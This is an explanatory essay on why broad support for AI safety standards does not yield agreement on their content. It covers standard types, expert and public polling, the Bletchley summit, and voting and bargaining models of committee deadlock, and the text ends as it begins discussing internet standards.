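# Why support for AI safety standards does not produce agreement on their content

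## What must a standard for AI controls settle?

An AI safety standard is a written set of rules, meant for many organisations to follow, for keeping AI systems from causing harm. Other industries have used such standards for more than a century, and some are very exact. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), the US federal standard for children's car seats runs to over 18,000 words and specifies the temperature at which testers wash the dummies' clothes. AI has few rules that precise. Many people want more of them, but as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out, it is often unclear what they mean by "standards" and which type they have in mind.

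### The basic terms

A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. It can be technical, such as a filter that blocks certain answers, or organisational, such as a review before release. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a control as a measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk". ERA's *Control*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, reproduces that wording. ISO adds that controls may not always have the intended effect, so a company can have a control in place and still have no protection.

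Safety is protection from harm that a system causes. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for drafters of standards from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it more strictly as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk here combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is one that society's current values accept in a given context. The guide also advises drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because the public tends to hear "safe" as a promise of no danger. To apply the definition, a technical committee can measure how large a risk is, but it must also judge whether society will accept that risk.

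Security means protecting the system itself from theft, tampering and misuse. It overlaps with safety because a thief who copies a model can strip out its safeguards, turning a security failure into a safety problem. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both, as the translator notes in *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a draft AI standard translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

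A principle, such as "AI should be safe", states a value without specifying how to check it. A law binds everyone it applies to, and an authority can enforce it. ISO/IEC's *Standardization and related activities* (2004), known as Guide 2, gives the usual definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results" for common and repeated use. Consensus here means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, and the standard's aim is "the optimum degree of order in a given context". World Trade Organization rules add that compliance with a standard is voluntary and reserve the term "technical regulation" for mandatory requirements, as ANSI (2022), the American standards institute, explains.

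A technical specification sets out the technical requirements that a product, process or service has to meet. It can be a standard, part of one or a separate document, according to *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from Croatia's standards body, HZN. For AI, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* and concluded that the established bodies should write standards for well-understood problems and leave fast-moving technical detail to specifications from more agile institutions. Many people call those specifications "standards" too, along with company policies and government guidance, which is a looser sense of the word than the one in ISO/IEC Guide 2.

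### Three kinds of standard

Standards also differ in what they specify. A performance standard sets a result to reach and leaves the method open. A prescriptive standard names the measure to use. A process standard requires an organisation to follow certain steps, such as assessing and recording risks, without setting the result. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, illustrate the first two with a car. One can check whether it stops within a given distance, or only whether it has brakes. A process standard would require the manufacturer to analyse the braking risks and keep a record of the analysis.

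China's national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets performance requirements. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, an assessment includes 300 questions that the service should refuse, and the service must refuse at least 95% of them.

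For a prescriptive example, take AIUC-1, a certification standard in the looser sense for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). To reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, it names particular safeguards: filters that check whether an answer rests on source material, and citations that the user can see. Trout and colleagues set this beside ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention hallucinations. It directs the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its systems, which makes it a process standard. (Three of the report's authors, Trout among them, work for the company that maintains AIUC-1, a conflict of interest that they disclose.)

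Real standards mix these kinds of requirements. The Chinese standard also prescribes a library of keywords with weekly updates, and an AIUC-1 certificate depends partly on scores in quarterly tests. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* tells federal agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible, because these leave suppliers the most freedom in how they reach the result. But Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, observes that performance targets can be hard to audit and easy to game, and that badly designed process standards invite box-ticking. The kinds also differ in how often they need revision. ISO/IEC 42001 can probably stand for about five years between revisions because it specifies so little about technique, while the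 company behind AIUC-1 revises its document every quarter.

### From one sentence to a standard

Nearly everyone accepts that a model should not help people build weapons. But a committee has to make six decisions before an engineer can follow that rule or an examiner can check compliance with it. Each decision has at least two defensible options.

The committee must say which systems the standard covers. It could set a threshold based on the computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps, and treats general-purpose models above it as a possible source of systemic risk. A developer can estimate that figure before anyone has tested the model. The committee could instead cover any model, however small, that can give real help with a weapon. This would include a small model trained on virology papers, but nobody knows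 whether the standard applies to a model until someone has tested it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal about published research, combines the two by adding a capability test for models below the computing threshold. Wherever the line falls, some developers will try to stay on the side that suits them, a risk that Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find in classification schemes generally.

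A standard must also define the harm it covers. "Weapons" could mean anything from a home-made rifle to a nerve agent, and "help" is even harder to define. A committee could count any working instructions as help, even if the same text is in a public library. A reviewer can apply that rule by reading the answer, and the rule doesn't change when other models get worse. Or the committee could count only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, so that a chemistry student can still ask what any textbook would explain. But then it has to choose the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If every company measures itself against the last release, each increase in risk can look small while the total grows.

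ISO and IEC give drafters a ranking of controls for all kinds of products. A manufacturer should design the hazard out if it reasonably can, add guards where it cannot, and rely on instructions to users last, since guards fail and people ignore instructions. Applied to a language model, the ranking favours removing weapons-related material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The guards would be refusal training and filters on questions and answers. The argument for them is that a developer can update a filter quickly and relax it for a vaccine laboratory that needs the same biology. A ban on weapons work in the terms of use would not be enough by itself, because ISO and IEC require drafters to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

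If the committee settles on a filter, it must also decide how strong the filter has to be. It could borrow the Chinese form and require refusal of 95% of 300 test questions, which is quick to test and easy to understand but allows 15 failures. If a persistent user had a 5% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and attackers do not stick to test questions, so the figure only illustrates how weak a high pass rate can be against someone who keeps trying.

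The committee could instead limit the risk that remains once the filter is running. Ziosi and colleagues give two precedents. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Such a limit ties the requirement to actual harm. But to use it for weapons, someone would have to estimate how likely it is that a stranger gets past the filter, has the skill and materials, and carries out the plan. Frontier developers mostly avoid that estimate and instead set capability thresholds, which are levels of model performance that trigger further controls. These thresholds capture whether a harm is possible better than how likely it is.

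A standard must also settle what counts as evidence that a control is strong enough, because two committees could agree on the required strength and still disagree about what proves it. A fixed set of test questions gives results that others can repeat and compare across companies, but developers can train their models to pass it. Experts who spend weeks trying to break the safeguards act more like real attackers. However, two teams may reach different findings, and a weak team's failure to break in proves little. Both kinds of evidence go out of date because researchers keep inventing new attacks. According to Trout and colleagues, the drafters of a standard must either revise its requirements as fast as the technology changes or fall back on phrases such as "state-of-the-art", which give an auditor little guidance.

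Finally, a standard must settle who judges whether a model meets it. The Office of Management and Budget counts both a supplier's own declaration and certification as ways to demonstrate that a product meets a standard. The developer knows its model best and, if it judges alone, does not have to show weapons-related test results to outsiders, but it has a financial interest in the result. An outside examiner has less at stake in the launch but needs access, expertise and funding.

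If six questions each have two possible answers, there are 64 possible standards, even before anyone debates specific numbers. For example, a "filter standard" could cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Each model must refuse 95% of a fixed set of 300 questions about weapons of any kind, and the developer reports the score. A "training-data standard" could instead cover models of any size that could add to the danger from mass-casualty weapons. The developer must remove the relevant material before training, and outside experts must attack the model and conclude that the remaining risk is below a set limit.

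A small model trained on virology papers is not covered by the filter standard but fails the training-data standard. Suppose a very large chatbot never learned dangerous biology but answers 20 of the 300 questions with explosives recipes from library books. It fails the filter standard, but nothing in the training-data standard would stop it. Neither standard is stricter in every case, so even a committee whose members all wanted strict controls could not decide by choosing the stricter draft.

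### How a voluntary standard gains force

The choice among such drafts matters partly because companies often cannot ignore the resulting standard. In 1894 property insurers, alarmed by fires from electrical equipment, founded Underwriters Laboratories to write standards and test products against them, though no law required anyone to comply. In 1996 the laboratory introduced a standard for arc-fault circuit interrupters, devices that cut the current when faulty wiring starts to spark, and by 1999 the US National Electrical Code required them. Trout and colleagues offer this history as a precedent for AI.

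Standards gain force most directly through law. Legislators and regulators can refer to a standard in a binding rule. US federal agencies must use voluntary consensus standards instead of government-only ones unless that would be unlawful or impractical, but they keep the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the relevant law. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, China's generative AI standard is formally only a recommendation, but services must meet its pass marks in the regulator's filing assessment. A legislature can also give certified companies a defence against lawsuits. Trout and colleagues warn that a premature or easily gamed standard could get locked into law.

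Contracts can have a similar effect without legislation. A government department may buy only from suppliers that follow a given standard. An insurer may contest a claim if the policyholder has let a certificate lapse, as already happens in cyber insurance with ISO 27001, the international standard for information security. Certification, an outside body's confirmation that a company meets the standard, also helps companies win customers. In some industries, a few dominant buyers demand it, which changes how their suppliers behave. Roberts and Ziosi expect less of this pressure in AI because the buyers of general-purpose models are spread across many sectors.

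In a negligence suit, a judge or jury has to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care. American courts use the Hand formula, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. A published standard helps the court identify which precautions a careful company would have considered. Trout and colleagues think certification alone will almost never decide a US case, though the records it generates can help the defence. The document a court consults doesn't have to be a standard in the Guide 2 sense. In cybersecurity cases, US courts rarely refer to ISO 27001 and usually turn to a free framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency. Trout and colleagues expect the agency's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to play the same part in cases about AI.

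## How far does the agreement reach?

Experts, voters and governments support AI safety measures by wide margins. But most of the evidence for this comes from questions and texts that don't cover the details a committee has to settle when it makes the six decisions.

### The 2023 expert survey

In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent 92 experts a list of 50 statements about what "AGI labs", including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, should do (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The 51 experts who replied rated the statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

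Every statement had an average above zero, and the average across all 50 was 1.39. About 98% of respondents agreed that labs should commission outside audits of powerful models before release. The same share supported external red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Respondents disagreed in 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings. A majority agreed with every statement except one, that labs should notify other labs before deploying a powerful model. About 42% agreed with that statement, and most of the others were neutral or did not know.

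The statement on audits reads: "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." This partly settles who does the audit, since it has to be someone other than the developer. But it doesn't define a powerful model, list the harms to look for, or rule out releasing a model that does badly. Two respondents could both strongly agree with the statement while one pictures a government agency with full access to the model and the other pictures a consultancy with a week of ordinary chat access.

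Another statement with 98% support called for "appropriate safety restrictions" after deployment, such as limits on who can use a model and whether it can reach the internet. A committee would still have to choose among those restrictions and decide how hard they must be to bypass. A statement that labs should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected" averaged 1.6. A standard would need a threshold in place of "sufficiently", and the statement doesn't specify a test or who would run it.

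Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, and some of their results fit that suspicion. Safety restrictions in general scored 1.8, but specific restrictions scored lower. Staged release scored 1.3, as did keeping powerful models closed unless the lab can show that opening them is safe. Offering a model only through an API, which lets customers use it without holding a copy, scored 1.2. But the best way to release a model depends on the model, and respondents may have given the specific statements lower scores for ignoring that.

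When asked which practices were missing, respondents proposed another 50, only two of which came from more than one person. At a workshop during the survey period, 21 of the invited experts discussed obstacles to best practices. They mentioned a lack of audit criteria and agreed definitions, and asked how to set thresholds and adjust them over time.

The sample matters too, because Schuett and colleagues picked experts with a record in AGI safety and governance, and they acknowledge a likely bias towards people they knew. They suggest that future surveys add safety engineers and specialists from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The 25 respondents from AI labs agreed more on average than the academics did (1.54 against 1.16). But lab staff were less supportive of notifying a government before a release (0.5 against 1.5), though this difference was not statistically significant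 in groups this small.

Nobody knows what the 41 experts who did not reply think. If all of them had rejected outside audits, support would have been 50 out of 92, or 54%. That is an extreme assumption, since people ignore surveys for many reasons, but it shows how much the 98% figure depends on who answered.

### Later expert surveys

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk, from attacks on critical infrastructure to discrimination, and then had them pick the ten that would work best together. Between 62% and 87% thought outside audits before release would be effective, depending on the risk, and almost two-thirds put audits among their ten. The range was wider for filters on questions and answers, from 51% to 84%. Whether an expert thinks a filter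 would work therefore depends partly on which harm the standard is meant to cover.

Uuk and colleagues recommend eight measures, each chosen by more than 40% of the experts when they picked ten from a list of 27. That is a low bar, because experts picking at random would choose each measure 37% of the time.

Participants also had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. An expert could therefore rate audits highly without saying how good an audit has to be or who should judge it. Uuk and colleagues warn that believing a measure would work is different from wanting it adopted. Only a quarter of the 303 people they invited took part. People from industry made up 17% of those invited but 8% of respondents, so the survey provides little evidence about the views of those who would have to implement the measures.

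Some experts who want firm oversight doubt that standards will provide it. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, questioned 29 European policymakers, researchers and others over two rounds in 2024. In the second round, 80% rejected continued reliance on "industry self-regulation through standardization, conformity assessments and code of practices". The question grouped three different instruments under an unflattering label, and only one person in that round came from industry. Yet when the same group rated forums for global cooperation on AI, standards work at bodies such as ISO and IEC scored highest. They may object more to companies regulating themselves than to standards.

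Experts also disagree about the risks that the controls are for. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned with catastrophic risks, but people who agree on this can still disagree about how likely or severe those risks are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study (a survey with repeated rounds of questions) of 272 experts. Disagreement was greater over risks such as misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and dangerous capabilities, which have no historical record on which to base an estimate. The researchers did not ask whether any measure would be feasible or effective.

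### What the public supports

Americans support AI safety rules about as widely as experts do. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,690 US adults, in which 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. About 80% would let the federal government block a risky one.

Support was as high for an "off switch". The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters from opt-in web panels, in which 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The pollsters did not specify a mechanism, and they note that an off switch could mean controlling access to specialised chips, withdrawing customers' access to a model, or cutting the power to a data centre. Voters who wanted different mechanisms would therefore have given the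 same answer.

The full questionnaire, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), includes differently worded questions put to the same people. Between 82% and 86% agreed with three statements about keeping AI under control, which were presented without counterarguments. Support was lower where the pollsters set out objections such as red tape, compliance costs or slower American development, at 70% for cybersecurity requirements, 65% for a formal safety review, 59% for government testing and 55% for shared international standards. The objections may explain part of the gap, but the questions also covered different policies, and the pollsters did not ask any of them both with and without objections.

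Majorities also favour AI safety when pollsters state a trade-off. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey in which 80% of US adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9% preferred speed. The survey did not cover which rules they wanted to keep. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (May 2026) reported that 1,002 registered voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation by 80% to 19%. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, found that a majority of 2,702 voters favoured stricter regulation even if the US might lose its lead in AI as a result.

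Slower progress and a lost lead would hurt the country as a whole, however. People might answer differently about things that affect them directly, such as a higher subscription fee or a chatbot that refuses their harmless chemistry questions.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested priorities outside the United States as well, with 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals, which varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. Putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal than putting innovation first. The other two features made about a quarter as much difference. (The 12 points are not comparable with the 80% in the American polls, because respondents were weighing three features at once.)

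Chinese, German, British and American respondents preferred government control, Brazilians leaned slightly towards companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The preference for safety was not statistically significant in China.

When people must choose between measures, their answers depend heavily on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's beat no regulation by 63% to 17% but lost to mandatory safeguards by 66% to 21%. An advocate could quote either result as the public's view of a ban. The safeguards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, but their description included preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons, which few people would vote against, and it included no detail about what a company would have to do to achieve this.

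Answers vary most on who should set or check the rules. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten favoured careful development, but fewer than a third backed any one overseer. Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026) reports a similar split among 2,840 voters. Government had more support in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026), a poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia taken soon after six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord.

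| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI? | Tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
| Verasight, April 2026 | Who should be responsible for AI safety? | Companies 43%, government 28%, independent third party 26% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Should government or companies lead on safety standards? | Government 62%, companies 24% |
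| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 | Should government do more, rather than companies regulating themselves? | Nearly 70% for government |
| Vigers and Lall | Who should test systems before release? (more than one answer possible) | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |

Some of this conflict comes from how pollsters divide the options. The three government answers in the Fox News poll add up to 61%, almost the same as the 62% for government-led standards in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Verasight's result is harder to reconcile with those two, but its respondents may have taken "responsible" to mean that companies have a duty to make their products safe, which is compatible with someone else writing the rules.

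### Shared principles and the Bletchley summit

Broad agreement on AI principles predates these surveys. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 documents from governments, companies and other organisations and found convergence on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. None of the principles appeared in all 84 documents, and the guidelines diverged on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. Under transparency, for example, one organisation might want companies to disclose source code and another only a system's limitations.

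Governments reached a similar agreement in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the countries attending adopted the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and the need to work together on them. It also records that some countries and leading developers agreed that states should test the next generation of models before release.

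The companies accepted "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. The countries agreed to develop "appropriate" state-led evaluation, "depending on their circumstances". A government could satisfy that wording by setting up a large testing institute or by doing very little.

Participants left the harder choices to later meetings. One suggestion was to require developers to prove a model safe before deploying it, perhaps only once it crossed certain capability thresholds. Another was for governments to limit how often a system may fail or surprise its users. Participants also debated open-source models, which might carry particular risks but might also help innovation and transparency. They agreed that the world needs common safety standards and that these should be "scientifically measurable", but the chair's summary does not specify what to measure.

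### The case for a wider consensus

Schuett and colleagues see broad support for abstract statements as useful because a field that knows which practices have backing can then work out the details. Most practices in their survey drew hardly any objections, and a standards committee does not need unanimity. But opposition often starts with the details. A lab that welcomes audits may fight a rule that gives auditors its model weights.

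Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that researchers mainly lack a process for reaching consensus, rather than the ability to reach it. The International Scientific Report on AI, which came out of the Bletchley summit, brings together evidence from many researchers, but its main purpose is not to form a consensus. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to build that consensus and learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

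IPCC experts meet repeatedly in working groups and try to reach agreement through discussion, without voting. When they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods, and can publish alternative interpretations and dissenting comments. Bommasani does not expect AI researchers to agree on everything. A standards committee could still learn from a similar process which disputes are about evidence and how strong that evidence is.

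Shared measurement would help most with those disputes. If researchers agreed on how to estimate a filter's failure rate, two committee members could stop arguing about whether a filter lets through one dangerous request in a hundred or one in ten thousand. They could still disagree about which rate to allow. Climate policy is divided in the same way. Scientists assess the effects of warming, but governments chose the Paris Agreement's limit of well below 2°C.

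## Why can people who all want a standard fail to agree on one?

Better evidence would shorten many committee arguments, but it would not guarantee a standard, even if every member preferred each of the proposed drafts to having none. The committee could still get stuck because of how it votes, because members favour different drafts, because some can gain by holding out, or because they agree on a word but not on what it means.

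### Majorities that go in a circle

Imagine a committee of three equal groups. It can adopt security rules (S), disclosure rules (R), outside testing (T) or no standard (N). The example is invented, and so are the rankings:

| Group | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security group | S | R | T | N |
| Disclosure group | R | T | S | N |
| Testing group | T | S | R | N |

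All three groups prefer any of the rules to having no standard. But two of the three prefer S to R, two prefer R to T, and two prefer T to S. So whichever rule the committee adopts, two groups would vote to replace it with another.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described cycles of this kind in 1785. They give power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the chair puts S against R and then the winner against T, the committee chooses T. Starting with R against T produces S, and starting with T against S produces R, so the chair can get any rule by introducing it last. Members can also manipulate the result by voting against their own favourite. When S faces R first and the security group votes for S, it ends up with T, its third choice. If it votes for R instead, R wins and then beats T, so the group gets its second choice.

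A points system doesn't help here. If a first choice earns three points, a second two and a third one, S, R and T get six each. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the problem is general. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always produce a consistent group ranking if it must also respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options only by how members rank those two, and give no single member the power to dictate the result.

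But cycles arise only with certain mixes of preferences. In 1948 another economist, Duncan Black, showed that majorities do not cycle when the options lie along a single line and each member likes an option less the further it is from their ideal. A committee that only had to choose a pass mark for refusals, somewhere between 90% and 99.9%, would probably meet those conditions, and the middle member's choice would beat every other. If the committee must also settle which systems to cover, which harms count and who judges the results, its options no longer lie along a single line.

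Even then, a cycle usually doesn't form. If three voters each rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%, produce a cycle. No cycle appeared when the AI Policy Institute had voters compare mandatory safeguards, a temporary ban and no regulation two at a time.

Most standards bodies seek consensus rather than a bare majority. That stops the cycle, because at least one group would object to each change of rule. But it also makes the first rule the committee adopts hard to replace, so each group has a reason to fight over the initial choice.

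### Rival favourites

Suppose two AI companies want a common format for exchanging reports of safety incidents. Format A resembles what Company 1 already uses, and format B resembles what Company 2 uses. In this table, with invented numbers, Company 1's benefit comes first:

| | Company 2 adopts A | Company 2 adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 adopts A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Company 1 adopts B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

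Both companies would rather share either format than use different ones. Once they match, neither gains by switching alone, so no one has to enforce the agreement. But they may fail to match if they choose at the same time without talking. In one stable pattern, each company picks its favourite 60% of the time, because any other rate would give its rival a reason to change its choice. They then choose different formats 52% of the time, and each earns 1.2 on average, less than the 2 it would have earned by accepting its rival's favourite.

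Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes, and the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that it describes much of the politics of communications. Scholars of international cooperation had mostly studied how states miss out on gains they could all share, for example because they cannot monitor one another. In Krasner's cases, states were choosing among outcomes on the Pareto frontier, where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Both matching outcomes in the table lie on that frontier, so the companies could not settle which one to pick by getting more information.

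Krasner found that before the 1970s, states mainly wanted to avoid outcomes that were bad for everyone, and there was little conflict over the radio spectrum. New technologies later changed states' interests and power, and they began to dispute who should get what. Relative bargaining power mostly decided these disputes. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites), states disagreed about basic principles and power was very uneven. They created no common rules, and the stronger states did as they pleased.

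The comparison applies only partly to AI safety. Two chatbots with different filters can both work, whereas two radio stations on the same frequency ruin each other's signal. Roberts and Ziosi point out that AI companies need little technical compatibility, unlike railways that have to share a track gauge. Krasner's account fits a shared format for incident reports better than a rule on how hard a model must be to misuse.

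### Standards that limit harm to others

A filter against weapons questions costs the developer money and annoys some customers, while most of the benefit goes to people who have never used the model. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, separate standards for problems of this kind from standards that help people coordinate. Traditional externalities such as pollution have the structure of a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Again with invented numbers:

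| | Company 2 complies | Company 2 does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Company 1 does not comply** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Company 2 complies, Company 1 gets 4 by cheating and 3 by complying. If Company 2 cheats, Company 1 gets 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. Company 2 faces the same choice, so both cheat and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both complied. Here the companies may agree completely on what the standard should require, but each still needs some assurance that the other will follow it.

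Repeated dealings can provide that assurance. If each company complies until it catches the other cheating and then never complies again, complying is in each company's interest as long as the next round matters at least a third as much as the present one. But if cheating goes unnoticed for four rounds, each round must matter at least about 76% as much as the one before. This helps explain why a company might support a standard in principle but oppose one whose violations nobody can detect.

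Abbott and Snidal also distinguish physical or technological effects from those that arise when governments make policy. If two countries require different safety tests, a developer selling in both has to run two. A shared standard can reduce this duplication even if neither test is better. Roberts and Ziosi find that many AI standards aim both to limit harm and to make national rules easier to combine. They argue that companies readily adopt compatibility standards but usually need regulatory, reputational or commercial pressure to adopt safety standards. Their interviewees reported low adoption of international AI standards, although some companies have begun to use ISO/IEC 42001.

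A safety standard can therefore raise both difficulties. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, criticises scholars, including Krasner, for asking which of the two games is more common. There are almost always many ways to write an agreement, so governments must first bargain over the terms and then enforce them. Two companies might both want outside testing but disagree about whether the tester should see the model's weights. After they agree, each might still have reason to hide a bad result from the tester.

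Fearon's argument may also explain why governments can sign vague declarations so easily. If nobody expects an agreement to be enforceable, a state has no reason to bargain seriously over its terms, because it can concede the wording and ignore it afterwards. By the same logic, a standard that a regulator is about to cite in law should attract harder bargaining than the same text published as advice.

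### Holding out

When members of a committee favour different drafts and each side can block the other, each may wait for the other to give in. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model this as a war of attrition, which the side willing to wait longer wins. They mainly study compatibility standards, but note that standards bodies use the same process for safety.

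In the model, two sponsors each have a proposal, and each knows only the quality of its own. The contest ends when one accepts the other's proposal. Both would rather have either proposal than none, but the sponsor of the adopted one gets a larger share of the benefit, perhaps because it holds patents or has a product that already meets the requirements. The two cannot compromise or pay each other to give way. Farrell and Simcoe think such payments are rare because they might break competition law, since consumers seldom take part in the negotiations. Payments could also tempt firms to submit weak proposals just to be paid to withdraw them.

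A sponsor with a weak proposal gives up early because it has less to gain from winning and expects the rival's proposal to be better. A sponsor with a strong proposal waits longer, so in the model's main equilibrium the better proposal always wins. But this waiting delays agreement, and the length of the delay depends on vested interest, which is the winner's extra benefit as a fraction of the loser's benefit. If the winner gets twice as much as the loser, vested interest is 1.

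If any quality between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a sponsor whose proposal has quality *q* waits −(*v*/*r*) ln(1 − *q*²) years before giving up, where *v* is vested interest and *r* is the rate at which the sponsors discount the future. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the sponsor of a proposal of quality 0.5 gives up after about seven months if vested interest is 0.2, and after almost three years if vested interest is 1.

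Delay can cost more than the better proposal is worth. For the same case, one can calculate the average quality of the adopted proposal after discounting for the wait:

| Winner's benefit compared with the loser's | Wait until one side gives up | Toss a coin at once | Neutral member waits, then tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Twice as large | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
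| Three times as large | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

When the winner gets three times as much as the loser, an immediate coin toss gives a better result than letting sponsors hold out until one gives in. A neutral member who knows nothing about the proposals' quality can do better than either by waiting for the weakest proposals to drop out and then breaking the deadlock. If the winner gets twice as much as the loser and the discount rate is 10%, the best time to step in is after about 14 months. If the benefits are equal, the sponsors settle at once and no neutral member is needed. Farrell and Simcoe doubt that a standards body could openly decide by lottery, since companies might then refuse to use the result. They suggest giving the neutral member a casting vote instead.

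The model may overstate how often the better proposal wins, because it assumes that sponsors differ only in the quality of their proposals. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard, so a large firm may win just because it can wait. Two other assumptions matter for AI safety. The calculation counts only the sponsors' benefits and leaves out people whom an unsafe system might harm during the delay. It also assumes that both sponsors want a standard, but a company that is better off without one has no reason to concede.

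Fearon adds that agreements meant to last are harder to reach. In the version of his model where both sides know each other's costs, if neither side gives way at once, the expected wait is (*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]). Here *x* − *y* is the gap between the better and the worse deal for each state, *r* is the discount rate, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two states' costs of having no agreement. With a gap of 0.2, costs of 0.5 each and a discount rate of 10% a year, the expected wait is about 13 months. Halving the discount rate doubles the wait. States that care more about the future find it easier to keep an agreement, but they have more to gain from holding out for better terms. A committee might therefore settle an interim guide faster than a standard that its members expect to live with for decades.

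### What happened to internet standards

The best evidence on delay comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards the internet runs on. Academics and government researchers dominated it in its early years. As the internet became commercial, the private-sector share of participants rose from roughly 50% in 1993 to over 80% in 2001. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) used this change to test whether commercial conflict slows a committee down.

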